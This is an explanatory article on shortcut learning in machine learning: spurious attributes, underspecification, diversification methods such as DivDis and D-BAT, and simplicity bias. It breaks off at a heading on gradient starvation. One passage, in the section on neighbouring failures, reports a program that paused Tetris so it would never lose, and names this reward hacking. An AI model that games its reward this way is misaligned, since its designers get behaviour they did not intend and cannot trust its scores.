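# Shortcut learning in classifiers and policies: why models rely on spurious attributes, and how well the remedies work

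## What a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a property of its input that correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no part in the task. The standard example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. It passes ordinary tests because the cows in them also stand on grass, but it fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together many such failures that researchers had studied under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

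Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, who tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when the questioner relaxed. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story, which one of them heard from a colleague. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different wall colours, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

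### Training and testing

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, say the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label *y*, say "cow". The developer collects *n* examples with known labels and chooses a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the parameters of *f* to make the average loss small:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

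Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization. A neural network first turns the input into a *representation*, an internal vector, and predicts the label from that vector, so whatever the representation leaves out cannot affect the prediction. The formula rewards correct predictions, however *f* reaches them. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write each example as a triple of input, label and some attribute *a*, such as the background, and *a* does not appear in the loss.

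Developers usually test a model on a random part of the collected data that they set aside before training. Because the split is random, the held-out examples follow the same distribution as the training data, so this is called an *in-distribution test*. An *out-of-distribution test* uses examples from a different source or with a different make-up. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran both kinds of test in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their classifier had an error rate of 19% on new pictures from the training locations and 41% on pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate at unseen locations was still more than double the rate at training locations, so the scenery outside the crop cannot account for the whole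 gap.

An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one camera location, hospital, year, or set of game levels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects to the habit of shuffling all environments together before training, because shuffling removes the information about which correlations hold in every environment and which vary between them.

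A *policy* is a model that outputs actions instead of labels. It maps observations to actions, such as a car's camera image to a steering angle. One way to train a policy is imitation learning, in which developers record an expert and minimize the average loss between the policy's action and the expert's, so the formula above applies with the action in place of the label. The policy can then learn to rely on anything that accompanies the expert's action, even a dashboard light that comes on because the expert has braked. The other way is reinforcement learning, which has no expert to copy. The policy receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

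### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into four nested sets. They illustrate this with a toy data set of images that each show a star or a moon.

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, such as "answer star whenever the image has a white pixel", since moons have white pixels as well.
2. Rules that get the training images right. Some of them depend on accidents of those particular images and break down on fresh ones, which is overfitting.
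3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test.
4. The intended solution, which keeps working out of distribution.

A shortcut passes the in-distribution test and fails the out-of-distribution one. It belongs to the third set and lies outside the fourth.

At least three rules can distinguish the stars from the moons in the in-distribution test. One uses shape. Another counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A third uses location, because every star is in the top right or bottom left of its image and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer fully connected network on these images, and it easily classified new images with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer matched the class, because it had learned location.

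The network has to combine height and side to apply the location rule, since neither gives the answer alone, so the rule is not especially crude. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image. It could still have used the difference in size. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right choice. People expect the network to use shape because they sort such pictures by shape themselves.

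### Cows and camels in numbers

The cow and camel example is a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues. It builds on work by Beery and colleagues, who showed a commercial image tagger photographs of cows on beaches. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, half of cows and half of camels, and the background matches the animal in 90% of them.

| Images | Number in training | Number in a reversed test | Answers of the background rule |
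|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 50 | all right |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 450 | all wrong |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 50 | all right |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 450 | all wrong |

The background rule labels images with grass "cow" and images with sand "camel". It gets 900 of the training images right and will score about 90% on an in-distribution test. It scores 10% on a test with the correlation reversed, and 50% on a test that pairs animals and backgrounds at random.

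A *core feature* is a property of the input that the intended decision rule uses, here the animal's shape. A *nuisance feature* is a property that the intended rule does not use, such as the background or the make of the camera, whether or not it correlates with the label. A *spurious attribute* is a nuisance feature that correlates with the label in the training data or, for a policy trained to copy an expert, with the expert's action. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious attribute and fails when the correlation changes.

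Each row of the table is a *group*, which contains all examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. The background rule averages 90% accuracy on the training data, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. *Predictivity* is how often a feature alone indicates the right label. It is 90% for background and 100% for shape, so a model that used shape perfectly would have a lower training loss than one that used background. Whether training produces such a model also depends on *availability*, which is how easily a given network can extract and use each feature.

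Information theory offers a second measure of how closely a feature and a label go together. The *entropy* of a variable *Y* is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a friend reports the result of a flip and is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty remaining after the report is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The *mutual information* between the report X and the coin Y is the reduction in uncertainty, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), or about 0.53 bits.

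In the cow data, the background predicts the label as reliably as the report predicts the coin, so it also carries 0.53 bits. It carries the same 0.53 bits in the reversed test, because a report that is wrong nine times in ten is just as useful to a listener who knows how often it is wrong. The trained model has no information about the reversal, so it still links each background to the label it usually accompanied in training.

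The correlation in this example comes from the world, since cows do graze on grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced ones, which arise only from how the data was collected. For example, a photographer's signature might appear on every picture of a waterbird and on no picture of a landbird. Better data collection would remove that correlation.

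### Hard cases

All these definitions depend on which rule the developer intends, and that is not always obvious, because context can be useful evidence. A person who sees a blurred brown shape in a meadow is right to lean towards "cow". Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for a regression model that spurious correlations can improve performance as long as the test data come from the training distribution. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for reliance on spurious features such as backgrounds, counts such a feature as harmful only when it is enough to trigger the prediction with no object of that class in the picture. Some networks make this mistake, and Geirhos and colleagues mention that one may label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep".

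If the developer wants habitat to count as evidence, the background is a core feature, and the developer has accepted the errors the model will make when animals turn up elsewhere. Steinmann and colleagues go further, noting that if someone wanted to sort birds by where they live instead of what they look like, plumage would be the spurious attribute.

When a feature is an effect of the condition being predicted, whether it is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, which radiologists look for in an X-ray, so the shadow is a core feature. The use of blood-pressure drugs is likewise an effect of diagnosed hypertension, and *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that used these drugs to predict hypertension. That model would not help with a new patient, who has no prescription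 yet.

Texture is even harder to classify as spurious or core, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Standard networks label a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". Texture is spurious if the intended rule uses shape alone, but it seems more natural to say that people use both and let shape decide when the two conflict. On that view, texture is a core feature and the network's fault is that it ignores the other features, which is roughly how Geirhos and colleagues put it. One way to resolve the ambiguity is to use I(*Y*;*S*|*C*), the information that a feature *S* gives about the label *Y* once the core feature *C* is known.

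Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature roughly as one that carries information about the target beyond what the core feature provides in training, so I(Y;S|C) > 0, but not in deployment, where I(Y;S|C) = 0. Texture, for example, is spurious if it adds to what shape provides in training but not in deployment. In the cow example, however, shape alone determines the label, so the background adds nothing even in training and is not spurious by this definition, although a network can still rely on it. The looser definition, which requires only a correlation with the label, covers that case.

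### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable enough to predict tides from the brightness of the night.

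Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on the causal definition of a spurious correlation. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it did not generalize to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it was harmful, and in 53 because a human would not use it. Many papers gave more than one reason.

Arjovsky and colleagues take the most common view, that a correlation is spurious if nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their example shows how far this definition departs from the one in statistics. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in every environment. For X₂ it is σ²/(σ² + ½), where σ² is the amount of noise in the environment, so it is about 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when σ² is 20. They call the correlation with X₂ spurious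 because it varies, even though Y causes X₂.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object to this usage in a footnote to their data model. In the model the label *y*, which is +1 or −1, comes first, and both kinds of feature follow from it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The parameters of z_c are the same in every environment, while those of z_e change. Since the label causes z_e, the correlation between them is causal, so Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that it is not spurious and use the term "environmental features" instead. They are right about the statistical meaning of "spurious", but the wider usage is still common, and the definition of a spurious attribute given above does not depend on causes.

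Researchers also disagree about how strong the correlation may be. Ye and colleagues require that a spurious attribute occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious, as in the stars and moons example, where location matched the class in every training image. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. They list three lines of work that define it, respectively, by failure under a changed distribution, a non-causal link to the label, and brittleness under adversarial attack.

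### Neighbouring failures

Overfitting is the easiest to distinguish from a shortcut. An overfitted model does badly on held-out data, so a routine test catches it, and more data of the same kind usually helps. A model that relies on a shortcut passes that test, and Geirhos and colleagues add that simply enlarging a data set rarely removes the opportunities for shortcuts.

Data leakage is a fault in how researchers prepare or evaluate data that makes a model's score too high for the claim they want to make. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Much of it involves no spurious attribute. For example, if the same patient's record is in both the training and the test set, the model can score well from memory. But a case can be both leakage and a shortcut, since leakage concerns the test and a shortcut is a rule the model learned. A well-known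 pneumonia classifier did worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as leakage because the test data did not represent the hospitals the claim was about. Geirhos and colleagues classify it as a shortcut because the model had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

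Adversarial perturbations are tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, that flip a model's prediction. Geirhos and colleagues regard them as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, since the changes alter faint patterns that do predict the label in the training data. An attacker has to search for a perturbation, usually against a particular model, whereas other shortcut failures can occur on ordinary inputs, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

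Geirhos and colleagues also use the term "shortcut" for a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. This is a loose use of the term, because pausing earned the reward the designers had chosen, and the result disappointed them without any correlation having to change. This behavior is usually called reward hacking. It comes from the reward function, whereas a shortcut in the narrower sense comes from a cue in the observations.

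## Why the training data do not settle which feature to use

Suppose every cow in the training images stood on grass and every camel on sand. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this version of the example to motivate its method. A classifier that used the animal and one that used the background would both label every training image correctly. The argument that the data provide no basis for choosing between them has three premises.

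1. Two rules that give the same answers on the training inputs have the same training loss.
2. They also score alike on any in-distribution test.
3. The learner has no other information about the task.

If all three hold, whatever leads training to one rule and not the other must come from outside the data.

The claim about training loss is simple arithmetic, since the loss depends on a rule only through its answers. The claim about tests needs slightly more, because two rules can agree on a sample and differ on fresh examples. They must agree on nearly everything that the data source produces. Lee and colleagues therefore work with the set of all rules whose expected loss on the training distribution *p* is at most some small number ε:

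$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

More data from *p* cannot give a strong reason to prefer one rule in this set to another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many such rules (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

### Exceptions to the correlation

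Most real correlations have exceptions, and these give the core feature an advantage. Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, has 4,795 training images. In 240 of them (5%), the background does not match the bird, so a rule that uses only the background gets those images wrong.

The core feature's advantage is small, though, and can disappear in two ways. First, a large network can use the background for most images and memorize the exceptions, which also brings its training loss to zero. Second, the core feature may be hard to recognize. If a model that uses only the bird misclassifies 6% of the training images, the background rule makes fewer errors.

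D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the best in-distribution rule has to use the spurious attribute. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, in which case a model that ignored the ink would score worse on an in-distribution test. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, some rule based on core features scores as well as any other, so a model can avoid the shortcut without losing in-distribution accuracy, but training may still return a rule that uses it.

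### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much models with equal scores can differ. Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model. Infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, which is 0.3 both when β is 0.4 and D is 10 and when β is 1.3 and D is 1. But the equations give a peak of about 40% of the population infected at once for the first pair of values and about 3% for the second. In the researchers' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

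They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

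In the text experiment, which bears most directly on shortcuts, D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured each model's gender associations by checking whether it rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so models with nearly equal scores relied on gender to very different degrees.

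Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure by choosing different markers from groups of nearly interchangeable ones. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on other subjects (rank correlation 0.135). The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for all but one of the four types tested.

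These experiments show that the seed matters, but the differences between seeds are small compared with the drop that all 50 image classifiers shared, from 76% to around 20%. Most of that drop must come from the data, architecture and optimizer they had in common.

### Assumptions that training brings in

The premise that the learner has no other information is false of any real network. Its architecture rules some features out, as it ruled out location for the convolutional network in the stars and moons example. Optimizers favour features that are easy to extract, and batch size also matters. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in a digit-recognition task. These influences come from outside the data, so it remains true that the data do not settle which feature to use. Nothing guarantees that the influences favour the feature the developer intended.

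In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pretraining on a much larger image collection raised average accuracy on pixelated images to 55.5% but did not remove the ambiguity. On images with altered contrast, accuracy still varied among models that differed only in their fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

Collecting more data helps only if the new examples distinguish between rules that fit the existing data equally well. A single photo of a cow on sand would distinguish a rule based on the cow from one based on the grass, which a million more photos of cows on grass would not do. In the video game CoinRun, if the coin is at the far right of every level, adding more such levels cannot distinguish "reach the coin" from "run right". A record of which environment each example came from can also help.

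### Keeping several rules and choosing later

If several rules fit the training data, a developer can train a model for each and choose between them later. Two methods published in 2022 do this, and both need unlabelled images in which the core feature and the spurious attribute indicate different classes.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share a representation. It minimizes

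$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first sum adds up each head's loss on the labelled data. The second adds up the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the unlabelled images. The third compares the mix of labels each head predicts on those images with an expected mix, which prevents a head from labelling every image as a cow. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three sums.

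Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a head could disagree with another by reversing its answers while still using the same feature. Such a reversal leaves the mutual information unchanged, as it did in the cow data. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background have 0 bits of mutual information on images that pair animals and backgrounds at random.

The developer then labels a few images on which the heads differ most, usually 16 in these experiments, and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set and reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with two heads. Two independently trained models reached only 34.8%, and choosing the better one the same way gave 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognize the bird. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of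 55.0% with the exceptions left in. The best competing method reached 81.1%, but it needed group labels for tuning and fell to 40.6% without them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in sequence. Their method, D-BAT, trains a model *h*₁ in the ordinary way and then a model *h*₂ that minimizes

$$L(h_2) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)\Big]$$

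Here *x̃* is an unlabelled image, and p₁(0) is the probability that *h*₁ gives to class 0 on that image. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models give different labels if each draws its label independently. If the true rule fits the training data, then the error of *h*₁ in the new conditions is at most its disagreement there with the most different rule that also fits. The method tries to find this worst-case rule by training *h*₂.

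For example, in a small case from their proof, colour *c* and shape *s* both equal the label, 0 or 1, throughout training, and *h*₁ outputs *c*. The unlabelled data contain only the pairs (*c*, *s*) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). To disagree with *h*₁, the new model must output 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1), which is the value of *s* in both cases.

The table gives test accuracy for the better of the two models. In the first three data sets, the spurious attribute predicts the label perfectly in training.

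| Data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test conditions | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour slides from new hospitals | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the coloured digits, the last column shows results from an easier task with five digits, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%. The method also needs some labels, because Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better model by its accuracy on a labelled validation set. For the three artificial data sets, the spurious attribute was random in that validation set.

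Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the performance of both D-BAT and DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the spurious correlation is fully reversed in those data. If animals and backgrounds are paired at random, the animal rule and the background rule agree on half the images, and D-BAT penalizes that agreement too. DivDis works best with random pairing. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the methods were used outside their best settings, and a developer without labels may not know which setting applies. Pagliardini and colleagues add that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut, because *h*₂ may learn to tell the unlabelled images from the training images and disagree only on the unlabelled ones.

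The choice of network also matters. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. In one experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled data. A fully connected network scored 89% with one unlabelled set and 55% with another, while a convolutional network scored 57% and 77%. So these methods still depend on assumptions from outside the training data, although they give the developer a chance to correct a wrong choice.

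### More than two candidate features

The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of perfectly correlated features. With two binary features, such as animal and background, the training data include only two of the four combinations, so four rules fit: follow the animal, follow the background, answer "cow" if either points to a cow, or answer "cow" only if both do. With *k* features, 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit, which is 16,384 for four features. Two well-chosen labels can identify the right rule if it uses only one of the four features, but if it may combine them in any way, the developer needs a label for each of the 14 combinations missing from training.

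Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small colour photograph from the CIFAR dataset. In training, each block predicted the label perfectly. They then measured how accurately the best head could classify by each block alone, where guessing gives 50%. With two heads, the best accuracy was 98% for the digit, 67% for the house number, 63% for the clothing and 52% for the photograph. With four heads, the figures were 99%, 75%, 66% and 53%. The extra heads helped most with the house number, but none learned much from the photograph, although a network trained directly on that feature reached 69%.

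Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two models on Waterbirds or on a set of household objects. They also proved that diversity alone does not guarantee that any of the models is accurate. For *n* new images in two classes, there are 2*n* − 1 ways to label the images such that any two agree on at most half of them and each is correct on at most half. With 100 images, 199 diverse models could therefore all do no better than chance.

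### When to keep a spurious attribute

So far the aim has been to find the rule that ignores the background. Benchmarks are designed around that aim. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant, although many real images show several objects in context. If a correlation will hold in deployment, a model that ignores it will be less accurate.

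*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives an example with coloured digits whose shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Suppose that colour is right 90% of the time in training. Wherever that correlation holds, a model that uses only shape is 15 percentage points less accurate than one that uses only colour. If the correlation may vanish, leaving colour right half the time, colour is more accurate on average when the probability *q* that the correlation holds satisfies 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.75, or *q* > 0.625. If it may reverse, so that colour is right only 10% of the time, *q* must exceed about 0.81. A developer who cares more about the worst case than the average should require a higher *q* still.

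The developer can sometimes measure the correlation between colour and label after deployment, even without labels, rather than bet on it. Let *p* be the share of new images on which colour is right. If shape is right on 75% of images and the two err independently, they agree on a share 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Agreement on 70% of images means that *p* is 0.9. Agreement on 30% means that *p* is 0.1, and the model should then reverse what it learned about colour. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves a general version of this result, which requires that the relation between shape and label stay the same and that shape and colour be independent given the label. Blurred images that hide both shape and colour would violate the second condition.

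If the attribute gives no information in deployment beyond the core features, relying on it can only hurt. Tanaka and colleagues show this for squared error by comparing a model *h* with *h̄*, the same model averaged over the spurious feature:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2]$$

The last term measures how much relying on the attribute hurts performance. But a developer who deletes the attribute and retrains gets a model other than *h̄*, and that model can be worse.

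*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example. The target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the core features. The spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, which adds no information to them. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Among the weights that fit it, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, the model is 2*z*₁, which ignores *z*₂. With *s*, it is *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The model with *s* is exactly right if α is 2, but it has a larger error than the model without *s* if α is negative or greater than 4. The training example is the same for every α, so it does not determine which model is better.

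## Why training favours the easier feature

When several rules fit the training data, networks usually learn the one whose feature is easiest to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues studied this tendency by building data in which they could vary how easy a feature is to extract without changing how well it predicts the label.

### Predictivity and availability

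Each example starts with a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: a shortcut feature *z*ₛ and a core feature *z*꜀. Both come from a normal distribution whose means depend on the label:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\, y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\,\mu_s \\ y\,\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

The sign of each feature indicates the label, so a feature's predictivity depends only on how far its mean lies from zero. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. The value of σ, which was 0.6 in the main experiments, sets how strongly the two features correlate within a class.

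The network does not see these two numbers. Hermann and colleagues multiply each feature by a random direction *w* of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor α, and then add the results:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Amplifying a feature means multiplying it by a positive constant. This makes the feature more available without changing its predictivity, because its sign stays the same. The equivalent in a photograph would be an object that covers more pixels. The researchers can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing its vector through a stack of layers with random weights before adding it to the input. The network then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

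Some reliance on the shortcut feature is justified here. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the optimal classifier uses both features and gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the optimal classifier. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and calculate a reliance score for each, which is +1 if the answers follow only the sign of *z*ₛ and −1 if they follow only the sign of *z*꜀. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

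When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the amplified one. They even relied more on a shortcut feature with 85% predictivity than on a core feature with 90% when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. This bias toward the amplified feature grew with the number of layers. Networks without a nonlinear activation function between layers showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a common one, ReLU or tanh, was enough to produce it. Networks also relied more on a feature nested under few random layers than on one nested under many.

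The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. The image classifier ResNet-18 relied more on the circle, the less predictive of the two, when it was four times as large as the square. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted. These changes make the background harder to use without altering how often it matches the bird, so they are good evidence that availability affects which feature a network relies on, independently of predictivity.

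### The kernel argument

For a very wide network, there is a mathematical reason why some features come first. A function called the neural tangent kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′), measures how much a training step on example *x*′ moves the network's output on example *x*. In the limit of infinite width this function stays fixed during training, and mathematicians can split the network's error into independent patterns, the eigenfunctions of the kernel. With squared-error loss, the error along pattern *i* shrinks exponentially:

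$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *t* is training time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the error along the slower pattern remains when the error along the faster one has fallen to 1% of its initial value. Amplifying a feature raises the eigenvalue of the pattern that depends on it.

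Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to analyse networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features however much each is amplified, and that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut feature whenever αₛμₛ is greater than α꜀μ꜀. If the shortcut feature has a predictivity of 85% and the core feature 90%, an amplification ratio of 1.24 would be enough. The theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples vary little within a class, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

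Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute the result for linear networks. They point out that real examples vary a great deal within a class, and they study data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a linear network trained with squared error gives cluster *k* a weight of

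$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where π*ₖ* is the cluster's share of the data, μ*ₖ* is its centre and σ̄² is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, both with centres at distance 1 from the origin. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common cluster has five times the influence even after training has converged. The two results do not contradict each other, because Hermann and colleagues varied the scale of the features and Lim and colleagues varied how many examples contain them. Still, a linear network is not safe from shortcuts in general.

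Lim and colleagues also measured how well labels aligned with the leading patterns of a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. "Shortcut labels" aligned better than the true labels. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the trained network predicted, which weakens this evidence.

### Simplicity bias

A feature can be easy for reasons other than amplification. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it requires. Their simplest feature is a number above 0.1 for one class and below −0.1 for the other, so one piece is enough. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the number line, so five slabs require four pieces.

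One of Shah and colleagues' data sets has 50 features, each of which determines the label perfectly. One is linear and the other 49 have five slabs each. To find out which features trained networks used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. Networks reached 100% accuracy with the slab features once the researchers removed the linear one, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

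The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. On these images, four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Averaging several independently trained networks did not help on these data sets, because each relied on the same simple feature.

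Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and a data set with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many noise features. After training, the weights on the slab feature stay close to their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to a much wider class of data, in which the features are independent given the label and exactly one of them separates the classes linearly. If training converges, an infinitely wide network of this kind depends only on that feature, even when others could also separate the classes.

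A model can easily learn a feature that people can't see. Some methods protect photographs from unauthorized use in training by adding imperceptible noise that ruins any model trained on them. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined the noise from four such methods. A linear classifier predicted an image's class from the noise alone with 91.5% to 100% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% from the clean images. The researchers then made linearly separable noise without using a network, and it worked as well as noise from the existing methods. Networks trained on the altered images learned the noise and largely ignored the objects.

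### Gradient starvation

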